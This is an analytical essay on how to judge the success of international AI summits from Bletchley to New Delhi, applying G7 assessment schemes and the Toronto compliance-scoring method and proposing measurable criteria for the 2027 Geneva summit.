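# Criteria for judging whether an international AI summit succeeded

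## What AI summits produce and why their success is disputed

At international AI summits, governments, technology companies, researchers and campaign groups discuss what to do about artificial intelligence. Britain held the first, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The AI Seoul Summit followed in May 2024, the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Switzerland is due to host a fifth in Geneva in June 2027. Each of the first four produced some mix of declarations, promises, new bodies and money, but none produced a treaty. Within days of the New Delhi summit's close, some informed people called it a grand success and others called it a failure.

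### The four summits

Attendance grew over the series of summits from about a hundred people to several hundred thousand. The number of signatories dipped at Seoul but rose overall from 29 to 92.

| Summit | Date | Scale | Main text | Signatories | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | 100 people, 30 countries | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU (New Zealand joined in October 2024) | None among the countries listed as present |
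| Seoul | 21–22 May 2024 | A "mini summit": leaders by video, ministers in person | Seoul Declaration (leaders); Seoul Ministerial Statement | 10 countries and the EU; 27 countries and the EU | China, from both texts |
| Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | Over 1,000 people, over 100 countries | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | United States, United Kingdom |
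| New Delhi | 16–21 February 2026 | 300,000 to 600,000 people, over 100 countries | New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact | 90 countries, the EU and one UN agency | No leading AI power; the US, China and the UK all signed |

Britain limited the first summit to 100 people, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU agreed that the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier AI, could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

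China did not sign the Seoul Declaration because it was not at the leaders' session that produced it. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* (2024) explains that the organisers invited China only to the ministers' meeting the next day. China's refusal came at that meeting. The Independent reported that it took part in the summit talks but did not sign the Ministerial Statement. CSIS's article on Paris compares the Declaration's 11 signatories with Bletchley's 29, which can mislead because the 11 are only the leaders who met by video. The ministers' text, in Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), has 28 names. Compared with Bletchley, Brazil, China and Ireland dropped out, and Mexico and New Zealand joined.

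France wanted a big event and got one. The copy of the Paris statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 60 signatories, including China, though CSIS counted 61. DW (2025) reported that the United States and Britain did not sign. Their reasons were nearly opposite. A British spokesperson complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security, while Washington reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity, diversity and the environment.

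Published totals for the New Delhi declaration differ because countries kept joining. The best figure is 92, probably reached between 24 February and 12 March 2026. When the declaration came out on 21 February, Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) counted 86 countries and two international organisations. By 24 February India's IT ministry counted 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026), after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined. The longest official list, from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), is undated and has 92 names: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. An earlier list of 89 names, in Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), lacks Colombia, Costa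 Rica and Guatemala. Because the count of 91 already included Costa Rica and Guatemala, Colombia must have joined after it. A commentary of 12 March, Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), already has the United States joining 91 others.

The number of signatories can rise even when some earlier ones do not sign again. Seven countries that signed in Paris (Djibouti, Monaco, Nigeria, South Africa, Thailand, Uruguay and the Vatican) are not on the New Delhi list, and neither is the African Union Commission. The list does not include reasons for absences, so a missing name is weaker evidence of disagreement than the United States' open refusal to sign in Paris.

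Attendance figures are even less certain. NeGD's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), from an Indian government agency for digital services, puts attendance at about 600,000, while Brookings gives 300,000 and Daily Sabah reported tens of thousands. Even a firm number would be hard to compare with Bletchley's 100, because Bletchley, unlike the Indian summit, was not open to the public.

### Five kinds of product

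Declarations by states get most of the attention, but AI summits also produce pledges by companies. At Seoul, AI developers made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which are voluntary promises about managing severe risks. At New Delhi, 13 companies endorsed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, according to CPPR's *India AI Summit*, a commentary from an Indian policy institute. *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026), a *Fortune* article, describes two promises, neither of which concerns catastrophic risk. The companies will publish anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use their systems, and they will strengthen testing in underrepresented languages and cultures.

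Some summits also lead to new bodies. Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, around the time of the Bletchley summit. In Paris, a group of founding members launched a platform and incubator for public-interest AI, and the signatories backed a network of observatories to study AI's effect on jobs. Some summits also produce scientific reports. The British government told Parliament that Bletchley had led to a "State of the Science" report under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An interim version came out for the Seoul summit, and the full report came out a week before the Paris summit.

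Summits also produce investment announcements. France announced more than €109 billion of investment at its summit. In New Delhi, the public broadcaster's News On AIR (2026) reported, electronics minister Ashwini Vaishnaw spoke of more than $250 billion for infrastructure and about $20 billion of venture capital. Nolan reports that he expected over $200 billion within two years. That is hard to reconcile with the two largest pledges in her article, $110 billion from Reliance over seven years and $100 billion from Adani by 2035. Spread evenly, those would bring in roughly $50 billion in the first two years. Some of the money also predates the summit or will go elsewhere. Microsoft's $50 billion covers the whole Global South up to 2030 and builds on $17.5 billion it committed to India the year before.

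It matters who made each promise. A government can choose whether to keep a commitment it made in a declaration, but it does not directly control whether the conglomerate Reliance builds a data centre. A host that counts the data centre among its diplomatic results is taking credit for a company's business plan.

### Why the texts are soft law

Soft law usually means written international undertakings that bind politically but not legally. A treaty legally binds the states that consent to it, usually by ratification, and some treaties let one party take another to a court or tribunal over a breach. The summit declarations do neither. A government that ignores one risks embarrassment, some loss of trust and awkward questions at the next meeting.

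The wording of the summit texts commits signatories to little. In the Bletchley declaration they "affirm", "encourage" and "resolve", and leave each country to act as it sees appropriate. The New Delhi text is even less committal, using the word "voluntary" ten times in about two pages. Its signatories "take note" of seven initiatives and guidance documents, a diplomatic formula that records awareness of something without endorsing it. The Seoul ministers came closer to a checkable promise, but they wrote only that they planned to identify thresholds for severe risk "with the ambition of" having proposals ready before the Paris summit.

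Nonbinding language makes wide agreement possible. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told the New Delhi summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI, yet the United States endorsed the summit's declaration. Brookings reads this as a sign that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation while opposing binding rules. A less generous reading is that endorsing the declaration was easy because it required nothing of any country. The New Delhi endorsement alone cannot settle which reading is right. But the same administration had turned down the Paris statement a year earlier, reportedly over its themes and wording, and it would have had little reason to do so if it thought such texts carried no political weight.

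### Outputs, outcomes and impact

Outputs are the texts and bodies a summit produces. Outcomes are the changes in how governments, companies and others behave. Impact is the effect on the underlying problem, such as fewer serious accidents with AI or a fairer spread of its benefits.

Suppose a hundred drivers who use a street with a school on it sign a pledge to stay below 30 kilometres an hour. The signed pledge is the output, slower driving would be the outcome, and fewer injured children would be the impact. Anyone can see the output on the day of signing. Someone has to measure the drivers' speeds to learn the outcome, and the impact may take years to show up in the accident figures, if it ever does.

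The same street shows the difference between compliance and effectiveness. Compliance is how closely a party's actions match its promises, whatever the cause, while effectiveness is the change that the agreement itself caused. If 95 of the hundred drivers keep below 30 in the month after signing, compliance is 95%. But if 90 of them drove that slowly the month before, the pledge produced a net gain of five drivers at most, and none if roadworks slowed those five down. On a second street, everybody drove at 60 before signing the same pledge and now drives at 40. Compliance there is zero, but if the pledge caused the change, it did far more for the children on that street than on the first.

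Compliance with a summit text doesn't always show whether the text had an effect. A government that promises to support AI research it already funds will comply without changing anything. A company that promises demanding safety tests but completes only half of them has broken its word, though it may still have made its models safer.

### Competing verdicts on New Delhi

India was the first to judge the summit. News On AIR reported that foreign ministry spokesperson Randhir Jaiswal called it a grand success, and Vaishnaw cited the investment pledges and the signatures of all the major AI nations. Pledges and signatures are outputs, which a host can count before the delegates leave.

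Amnesty International's *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices of governments* (2026) came out as the summit closed and applied a much harder test. Erika Guevara Rosas, a senior director at the human rights organisation, contrasted the summit's rhetoric with what she described as harmful uses of AI by the Indian state. She judged the summit by the conduct of governments and technology companies. No summit in the series could have met that standard by its closing day. That does not make the standard wrong, but Amnesty's verdict and Jaiswal's have little bearing on each other, because the declaration could have 92 signatories while every abuse that Amnesty alleges continued.

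Konstantinos Komaitis gave a more mixed assessment in DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026). He welcomed a broadly supported baseline of principles and a less Western conversation, but faulted the declaration for having no means of enforcement and for omitting two new UN processes, a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. He cares about follow-through and durable institutions. The New Delhi signatories did leave out both UN processes, which the Paris signatories had mentioned by name. Komaitis also conceded that no earlier summit had set out to produce binding standards, so the missing enforcement is a fault of the whole series more than of India.

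Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, judged the summit on inclusion. India would also call the summit inclusive, because it drew an enormous crowd and was the first in the series to take place in a developing country. Alanoca and Okolo acknowledged the crowd but measured inclusion by who could influence the agenda. They reported that civil society groups were missing from the main discussions while the heads of technology companies were there, that the dates clashed with Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, and that the only all-women panel got the last session of the last day in a distant room.

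People who agree on what to measure can also disagree about what to compare it with. Nolan quotes two reactions to the companies' pledges. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, compared the pledges with having none and thought it a good sign that the companies had made any. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, compared them with what attendees were worried about. He objected that urgent concerns raised in the corridors, from child safety to loss of control, never reached the official outcome.

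Brookings described a shift in the international agenda from safety towards the spread and use of AI, without giving an overall verdict. People will see that shift as a success or a loss depending on whether they wanted it.

Investment, the host's favourite figure, is a poor measure of an international summit, since a trade fair can attract investment too. Most of the remaining disagreement comes down to five yardsticks:

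- On pledges kept, a summit succeeds if governments and companies go on to do what they promised there.
- On institutions that last, it succeeds if the bodies and reports that came out of it are still doing useful work years later.
- A summit spreads norms if governments and companies that did not first adopt its standards of proper conduct come to accept them.
- Inclusion is a matter of whether the countries that AI affects, China and the Global South among them, have a real say in the result as well as a seat.
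- On developers' behaviour, it succeeds if AI companies build, test and release their models differently because of it.

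## Choosing the criteria and the date of judgement beforehand

Criteria such as inclusion or pledges kept are of little use unless someone writes down, before the summit opens, what result would count as failure. Once people know what a summit produced, they tend to judge it by its strongest results, such as the number of signatories or the size of the investment pledges. Almost any summit can be judged a success this way, because every summit produces something. Critics can make the same mistake by judging a summit on whatever it did not produce.

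Hosts are especially tempted to choose the criteria afterwards. After Bletchley, the British government told Parliament that the summit had firmly established the country as a global leader on AI safety, which was not one of the five objectives it had published two months before the summit. Switzerland has not yet held its summit, but according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026), Albert Rösti, the minister whose department leads the preparations, was already convinced in September 2026 that it would be a success despite a fairly small budget. Anyone who wants to check that forecast needs to decide now what would count as failure.

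Criteria chosen before a summit can still be too easy or too narrow. This depends largely on whether they come from the host, from outsiders with their own priorities, or from a general scheme that scholars wrote for other summits.

### The host's aims

The UK government published its objectives for Bletchley on 4 September 2023:

1. A shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and of the need for action.
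2. A process for future international collaboration on frontier AI safety, including support for national and international frameworks.
3. Appropriate measures for individual organisations to take to make frontier AI safer.
4. Areas for possible joint research on AI safety, such as evaluating what models can do and developing new standards.
5. A showcase of how safe development will allow people to use AI for good around the world.

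The host's own objectives are a natural starting point, because the host can hardly object to them. But hosts write aims they expect to meet. None of these five has a number, a deadline or a named actor, and speeches alone would meet the fifth.

The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), published on closing day, lists results under all five objectives. For the first two, it cites the Bletchley Declaration and the plan for a scientific report. For the third and fourth, it cites an agreement between some countries and companies on government-led testing of new models before release, and Britain's new AI Safety Institute. It also mentions the safety policies of seven developers, published five days before the summit opened. For the fifth, it cites an £80 million programme to support responsible AI in Africa.

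The testing agreement went further than the objectives required. Five out of five is a fair score for the summit as of its closing day, but it would have been hard to score much lower. Participants also discussed some much more ambitious ideas, such as giving voluntary commitments legal force or presuming some models dangerous until their developers prove them safe, but left these for later summits. Postponing them did not lower Bletchley's score because none of the five objectives mentioned such measures.

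### General schemes from research on the G7

An assessor who distrusts the host's aims can borrow a scheme from research on the G7, the group of large democracies whose leaders have met every year since 1975 (as the G8 while Russia belonged). Kirton (2010), in *Assessing G8 and G20 Performance, 1975–2009*, describes three. The oldest, which Robert Putnam and Nicholas Bayne published in 1987, is a scale of cooperation with four levels:

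- **Mutual enlightenment:** leaders share information about where their national policies are heading. At an AI summit, governments might tell each other which tests they plan to require of developers.
- **Mutual reinforcement:** leaders help each other to pursue good policies against resistance at home. A science minister might use a summit promise to get money for a safety institute out of a reluctant finance ministry.
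- **Mutual adjustment:** governments try to accommodate or narrow their differences. Two countries with different testing rules might agree to accept each other's results.
- **Mutual concession:** leaders agree on a joint package of national policies meant to make everyone better off. One country might relax its controls on chip exports in return for inspections of the other's AI laboratories.

The G7 has occasionally reached the top level. *Has the G8 Summit Met Its Objectives?* (Bayne, 2005) describes a 2002 deal in which the United States backed $1 billion more for debt relief, and the other members agreed in return to put up $10 billion over ten years to clean up nuclear and chemical materials in Russia. The declarations of the first four AI summits contain nothing similar. Most of their content belongs on the first level, though some of the testing agreements may belong on the second.

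Bayne later developed six criteria of his own, and Kirton proposed six functions that a summit can perform.

| Scheme | Criterion or function | What an assessor would look for at an AI summit |
|---|---|---|
| Bayne | Leadership | Leaders settled a dispute that their officials could not |
| Bayne | Effectiveness | Leaders reconciled pressure at home, for example from national AI companies, with what other countries needed |
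| Bayne | Solidarity | Participants held together behind the agreement |
| Bayne | Durability | The agreement solved a problem for good |
| Bayne | Acceptability | Countries and groups outside the room readily accepted the result |
| Bayne | Consistency | The AI agreement fits the same governments' policies on, say, trade or energy |
| Kirton | Domestic political management | Leaders gained support at home |
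| Kirton | Deliberation | Leaders had a real conversation with each other |
| Kirton | Direction setting | They agreed on shared principles |
| Kirton | Decision making | They made commitments |
| Kirton | Delivery | They kept those commitments |
| Kirton | Development of global governance | They built new bodies, or changed how existing ones such as the UN's work |

In *Reforming the International Financial Architecture*, Bayne worded five of his criteria as questions and applied them to past G7 deals on finance. He left out solidarity there, so the table's solidarity row uses the word's ordinary meaning. His "effectiveness" concerns reconciling domestic and foreign pressures, not the change an agreement causes.

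The schemes can give different results for the same summit. New Delhi would do well on Bayne's acceptability, with 92 signatories, and on Kirton's direction setting. It would do badly on decision making, because its text is thoroughly voluntary, and would sit near the bottom of Putnam and Bayne's scale. Kirton's first function would give Britain some credit for its claim to global leadership if the claim impressed British voters. An assessor who picks the scheme after the summit therefore has nearly as much freedom as one who picks the criteria afterwards.

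A general scheme allows comparisons between summits, and no host can tailor it. But these schemes cover what governments do. The companies that build AI also attend AI summits and make their own promises, so an assessor would need to add at least one criterion for companies.

### Outsiders' aims: three tests for Paris

In January 2025, about a month before the Paris summit, *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit* named three outcomes by which to judge it: securing the future of the summit series, getting senior engagement from the United States and China, and showing progress on past safety pledges. Dennis, Clifford and colleagues wrote the paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. The three tests are more specific than Britain's objectives, but whether the summit met them depends heavily on how one reads them.

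If the criterion is only that more summits followed, for example, the Paris summit succeeded. In *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025), the Swiss Federal Council named India as the next host and offered Geneva for the summit after that. Swissinfo (2026) reported that the United Arab Emirates will host in 2028.

But Paris mostly failed on a stricter reading that includes Dennis and colleagues' other hopes: an agreed focus, a more transparent way of choosing hosts and a regular schedule. They suggested advanced AI trust and safety as the focus, but a year later the New Delhi summit moved towards the spread and use of AI. They thought the existing gap of six to nine months between summits might suit the speed of the technology, though they admitted it would be hard to maintain. The gap after Paris was twelve months, and the one after New Delhi will be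 sixteen. They also wanted hosts to be chosen two summits ahead, which had happened by February 2026 but not by the end of the Paris summit.

The test on the United States and China is harder still to score, because its wording changes within the document. It first refers to senior "engagement", then to a need to "re-secure commitments from both nations", and finally to senior "leadership". The United States sent its vice-president, JD Vance, but did not sign the statement, so it passes on engagement and fails on commitments. Whether it passes on leadership depends on whether arguing against a summit's conclusions counts as leading it. China sent a vice-premier and signed the statement, having signed neither of the Seoul texts, so it passes on at least the first two wordings.

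Progress on past pledges mainly meant the safety frameworks that 16 companies had promised at Seoul to publish in time for Paris. Dennis and colleagues did not say how many companies had to publish for this to count as progress. If, hypothetically, ten had published by the deadline, that would be progress from zero, but six companies would have broken their promise.

This test also partly measures earlier summits. The full scientific report was ready in time for Paris, but work on it dated from Bletchley, and the companies' deadline was set at Seoul. Paris's own target that was easiest to check was getting more companies, especially Chinese ones, to sign the Seoul commitments, since Zhipu AI was the only Chinese company that had signed at Seoul.

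Using the same document, a lenient assessor can therefore pass Paris on three tests, while a strict one can fail it on at least the first two. Tighter wording would have removed most of the doubt. The second test could have been split in two, one for whether each country sent at least a minister and one for whether each endorsed the main text. The third could have required, say, 14 of the 16 frameworks by the first morning.

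Outsiders also bring their own priorities. France organised its summit around public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. The three tests cover parts of the last two themes and none of the first three. An assessor who cares most about jobs could accept every result above and still not know whether the Paris summit had succeeded.

### Grading the text against goals set in advance

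The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto routinely combines the host's agenda with outsiders' judgement. *2026 Evian Summit Goals Set and Met* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) lists two sets of goals for the G7 summit in Evian, France, on 15–17 June 2026, one arranged by subject and the other by G7 member, with the grades for each. The group's analysts drew the first set from the French agenda, unfinished business from earlier summits and global agreements such as the Sustainable Development Goals, and the second from national speeches and policy statements.

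The group published its goals on 13 June, two days before the summit. The analysts then searched the summit's documents for passages that matched each goal, graded every match from A+ to F, and published the results on 18 June. The average score was 64% for the 83 goals grouped by subject and 75% for the 42 goals grouped by member. Members' scores ranged from 59% for the United States to 87% for Japan, so some governments got much more of what they wanted into the documents than others.

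The grading scale inflates those averages, because it runs from 45% for an F to 90% for an A+. All seven goals on foreign interference got an F, and the subject still scored 45%. If an F (no match) counted as 0% and an A+ as 100%, the 64% would become about 42% (19 of the 45 points between an F and an A+) and the 75% would become about 67%.

The larger problem is that vague commitments can earn a good grade. The analysts gave a B, worth 75%, to the goal of having the G7 commit to stronger international cooperation on assessing, evaluating and mitigating AI risks. They matched this goal to two passages. In one, the leaders asked their finance ministers and central bank governors to "further discuss" AI's opportunities and potential risks, including in the financial sector. In the other, they encouraged more dialogue between cybersecurity agencies. Neither passage contains an assessment method,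 a test or a deadline. The first passage also earned a C− under labour, where the goal was to give workers access to lifelong retraining.

The analysts worded their goals as closely as possible to the style of G7 documents to make matching easier, but this also makes it easier for vague language to satisfy a vague goal. Because the grades came out the day after the summit, they could not reflect anything a government did as a result. The Toronto group scores compliance separately. Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen's grades measure how much of an expected agenda appeared in the summit's documents, which is still worth knowing. An assessor of the Geneva summit could use the same timetable and give a zero to any goal with no match in the documents.

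### Closing day, one year and three years

Two assessors who agree on every criterion may well reach different verdicts if one reports on closing day and the other three years later. The experience of the G7 shows that the later verdict can be better or worse.

The Halifax summit looked like a success in 1995, but less so by 1997. According to Bayne, after Mexico's collapse the leaders agreed a four-point plan to prevent financial crises, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank rapidly adopted it. But governments were slow to commit the money and made only limited progress on regulation, and in 1997 a worse crisis broke out in Asia.

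The 1999 Cologne summit, by contrast, looked more successful when judged later. The leaders wanted three-quarters of 41 eligible poor countries, or about 31, to have debt relief agreed by the end of 2000. When the next summit met in July 2000, nine countries did, or 29% of the target. By the end of the year the number was 22, or 71%. The leaders still missed their target, but a judgement made in July would have suggested that the programme had stalled, when it was in fact progressing slowly.

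One part of an agreement can also outlast another. At Rambouillet in 1975 the leaders accepted floating exchange rates and promised to counter short-term swings in currencies. Within three months the IMF had agreed to write the acceptance of floating rates into its legal articles, and it lasted. The promise to counter swings relied on informal cooperation, and the Reagan administration ignored it from 1981 to 1984. Bayne concludes that informal arrangements do not endure. If that holds for AI as well, the AI summits' agreements will not last either, because the series has produced only soft law. But four episodes in international finance are weak evidence for a general rule.

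In his 2005 paper, Bayne adds that G7 summits rarely solved a problem at the first attempt. Results usually came when leaders returned to the same subject year after year. Changing national policies on energy, for example, took three successive summits, from 1978 to 1980. A verdict on the 1978 summit after one year would have been too harsh.

The verdict on Bletchley's first objective, a shared understanding of risk, also depends on the date chosen. By closing day, the United States and China had both signed a text about catastrophic harm, which was a strong result. A year later, the interim scientific report was out, but China had not joined the Seoul texts, and the government that set the objective had left office. By November 2026, three years on, the full report had appeared and the summits had continued, but the United States had refused to sign in Paris and the agenda had moved away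 from safety.

The longer an assessor waits, the more other causes they have to rule out. A three-year verdict also comes too late for the next hosts, since Seoul, Paris and New Delhi all took place within three years of Bletchley. It makes sense to fix all three dates in advance and judge different things at each. On closing day, an assessor can check what the texts contain and who endorsed them; after one year, whether participants have done what they promised to do first; and after three, whether the results have lasted and made a difference. The one-year verdict is probably the most useful, because it can still influence what people do.

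### Sample criteria for Geneva

The fifth summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) by BAKOM, the Swiss communications office. The theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity and progress for all, and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. The government wants partnerships, initiatives and joint approaches whose impact lasts beyond the summit.

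Swiss officials have also mentioned other aims. In June 2025 the government wanted to shape the international debate, strengthen Switzerland's position as a research hub, and highlight international law and fundamental rights. The August 2026 priorities do not include this last aim. According to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026), Rösti said in July 2026 that Switzerland would emphasise the participation of developing countries and closer links between rules, science and practical use. In *From New Delhi to Geneva*, Schneider, speaking as a Swiss ambassador, promised to build on the outcomes of the four earlier summits.

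None of these aims includes a number. The Swiss have deliberately left their framework open to accommodate new developments. This is sensible in such a fast-moving field, but it also leaves room to redefine success later. The preparations began with a workshop that ICT4Peace (2026), a Swiss-based organisation, hosted in April 2026 at the government's invitation. There, the organisers did ask 40 participants for outcomes that someone could implement and measure.

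The criteria below turn the stated aims into tests that Geneva could fail.

| Swiss aim | By closing day, 22 June 2027 | By June 2028 | By June 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiatives with lasting impact | At least three new initiatives each have a named lead, a budget and a first deadline | At least two have met that deadline | At least one still has funding, and people outside its founding members use its work |
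| Prosperity for all, with developing countries taking part | A developing country leads or co-leads at least one of the initiatives | At least ten developing countries have received computing power, data or training through them | At least five of those countries still use what they received |
| Trustworthy, responsible and safe use | The main text has at least one safety promise with a named actor and a date | The actor has kept the promise | The actor still does what it promised |
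| Building on earlier summits | The hosts publish a list of past pledges and the state of each | The hosts of the 2028 summit have taken over the list | The list is still up to date |
| International law and fundamental rights | The main text names specific legal obligations | At least three signatories have cited them in a national AI law or policy | At least one regulator or court has applied such a law or policy |

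The thresholds are judgement calls, and anyone who finds them too low or too high can change them until the summit opens. The conditions attached to the numbers matter more. The signatories at New Delhi took note of seven initiatives and guidance documents, so a threshold of three with no conditions would be easy to meet. Conditions such as a lead, a budget and a deadline are much harder to meet just for show.

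Criteria based only on the host's aims would miss whether the leading AI powers take part and how AI companies behave, which many outsiders care about. The list should therefore have separate entries for whether the United States and China each send at least a minister and whether each endorses the main text. A modest test for companies would be that at least three leading developers have promised a specific change in how they test or release models by closing day, and that all three have made the promised change by June 2028.

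## Scoring whether pledges were kept

The Toronto researchers who grade summit documents also score what governments do afterwards. They have published compliance reports on the G7 every year since 1996, and later added the G20 and the BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes China and India. Theirs is the best-developed method for scoring summit promises that no court can enforce. Its rules are in the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026), which Kirton and his colleagues last revised in May 2026. The analysts work in seven steps:

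1. Extract every commitment from the summit's documents.
2. Pick a manageable number of priority commitments.
3. Write a scoring rule for each one.
4. Collect evidence of what each member did between that summit and the next.
5. Give each member +1, 0 or −1 on each commitment.
6. Average the scores.
7. Convert the average to a percentage.

### What counts as a commitment

A passage has to pass five tests before the analysts will treat it as a commitment.

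- It must be discrete, which means that it contains a single action or goal. A pledge to import less energy through conservation and through alternative sources counts as two commitments, because it names two actions.
- It must be precise enough for someone to check. Goals such as "peace" or "prosperity" usually fail on their own, but "growth" passes because economists measure it by GDP.
- It must be politically binding. This depends mostly on the verb.
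- It must concern the future. A promise to continue something counts, but praise for past work does not.
- It must be collective, in the sense that the members bind themselves or a body they control. "NATO should" can be a commitment when the G7 writes it, but not when the BRICS countries do, since none of them belongs to NATO.

The manual sorts common verbs and phrases into three groups:

| Usually a commitment | Depends on the context | Not a commitment |
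|---|---|---|
| will, agree, commit, pledge, promise, endorse, intend to | support, promote, encourage, stand ready to, should | welcome, urge, note, recognize the importance of, emphasize, look forward to |

"Support" shows how fine the distinctions can get. Supporting the work of an institution counts as a commitment, while supporting its principles does not.

### From a list of promises to a percentage

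A G7 summit can produce well over a hundred commitments, more than the analysts can check. They first select for importance and balance, taking at least two from each of the summit's main themes. They may then favour commitments that a government can fulfil within a year, that leave reliable public evidence, or that are easy to write a scoring rule for. This keeps the work manageable but probably also raises the average score, because governments can most easily neglect promises that are slow to fulfil or leave little public evidence.

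Ideally, one person then drafts the scoring rules for all the chosen commitments, so that the level of detail stays consistent. Each rule describes what earns each score. For example, if leaders promised to attend a later summit, a country gets +1 if its leader goes, 0 if a deputy goes, and −1 if it sends a lower-ranking official or nobody.

A score of +1 generally means full or nearly full compliance, and −1 means the member made no progress or acted against the promise. A 0 can mean that the work is still in progress, or that something outside the executive branch, such as a parliament, hindered it.

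Each government scores +1 for keeping a pledge, 0 for partly keeping it and −1 for doing nothing. The percentage is (average score + 1) / 2, multiplied by 100. Suppose ten governments promise to open an AI safety institute before the next summit. Six open one, two hire staff but don't open one, and two do nothing. The average is (6 − 2) / 10 = +0.40, which converts to 70%, although only 60% of the governments kept the promise.

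The difference comes from the half-finished institutes, because the percentage equals the share of full scores plus half the share of partial ones. If all ten governments had hired staff and none had opened an institute, the score would be 50%, even though no government had fully kept its pledge.

### Missing evidence and causation

When analysts search every source they can think of and find no evidence either way, the member gets −1. This rule can lower the average score a lot. Suppose five of eight members complied fully, one complied partly, and analysts found no information on the other two. The average is +0.38 (69%) if those two count as −1, and +0.83 (92%) if they are left out.

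The Global Governance Program's manual is inconsistent about how to treat members when data is lacking. Analysts should score them −1 according to the main text, but exclude them according to the report template at the back.

Which rule is better depends on the promise. If a government has promised to pass a law or publish a report, a thorough search that finds nothing is good evidence that it didn't. But if a company has promised to guard its models against theft, it has good reasons not to publish the details, so a −1 might only penalize it for keeping them private.

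Under the second rule, analysts do not have to show that the summit caused the action, though evidence of a link strengthens the case for a good score. Compliance is supposed to involve a conscious effort, but a government that fulfils a promise by chance can still get credit. A government can even get +1 for something it finished before the summit. If the leaders promise to ratify a treaty, a country that has already ratified it complies fully as long as it doesn't withdraw.

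Scoring whether governments kept a pledge, without asking why, is feasible because tracing the reasons for a single policy decision can take months. But it also means that governments that were already doing what they pledged before they signed would all score +1.

### The Kananaskis results

G7 leaders made 148 commitments at their June 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada. The Toronto group chose 20 of them and followed them until 1 June 2026. The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) gives a final average compliance score of +0.61, or 80%. The final scores for the previous four summits were higher, between 90% and 96%.

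Assessing eight members (the EU counts as one) on 20 commitments produced 160 scores. Members complied fully (+1) in 106 cases (66%), partly (0) in 45 (28%), and not at all (−1) in nine (6%).

Scores varied widely around the average. Four commitments scored 100%: biodiversity, investment in quantum technology, border management and infrastructure. The lowest score, −0.38 or 31%, went to a promise to develop a roadmap for a critical minerals market based on common standards, which no member fully kept. Among the members, the EU scored highest at 95% and Japan lowest at 65%.

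Two of the 20 commitments were about AI, and each scored +0.75, or 88%. In the first, the leaders promised to sustain investment in programmes that help small and medium-sized businesses adopt AI. In the second, they promised to use AI to help build secure and affordable energy systems and supply chains. Nobody failed on either commitment, but Japan got partial scores on both, the United States on the first and Britain on the second.

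Those are good results, but they are weak evidence that governments would keep a promise on AI safety. Both commitments concern using more AI, which most governments want to do anyway, and the first only required them to continue what they were already doing. The 88% is better evidence that the method works on AI promises than that AI summits will achieve similar results.

### Testing the New Delhi Declaration

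The table below applies the five tests to five clauses of the New Delhi Declaration, using the text from India's Ministry of External Affairs. Some of the answers are debatable.

| What the signatories wrote | Discrete | Precise | Binding | Future | Collective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They "take note" of a charter on wider access to AI | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| They "recognize the importance" of affordable AI resources | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
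| They "will work to foster shared understanding" of how AI could serve humanity | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| They "remain committed" to advancing their shared aspirations | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| They "look forward to" continued cooperation | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

None of the five clauses passes every test, and the rest of the declaration does no better, because its main verbs are also "take note", "recognize", "underscore" and "acknowledge". "Endorse" is on the manual's list of commitments, so the first clause would at least have passed the binding test if the signatories had endorsed the charter instead of taking note of it.

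With no commitments to score, the compliance score is undefined because it would require dividing zero by zero. The correct entry is "no scorable commitments", which is itself a finding about the summit. A score of 0 would be wrong because an average of 0 on this scale converts to 50%, which would suggest that the signatories had kept about half of their promises. A score of −1 would be just as wrong because it would mean that the 92 signatories had broken their promises, when they had made none.

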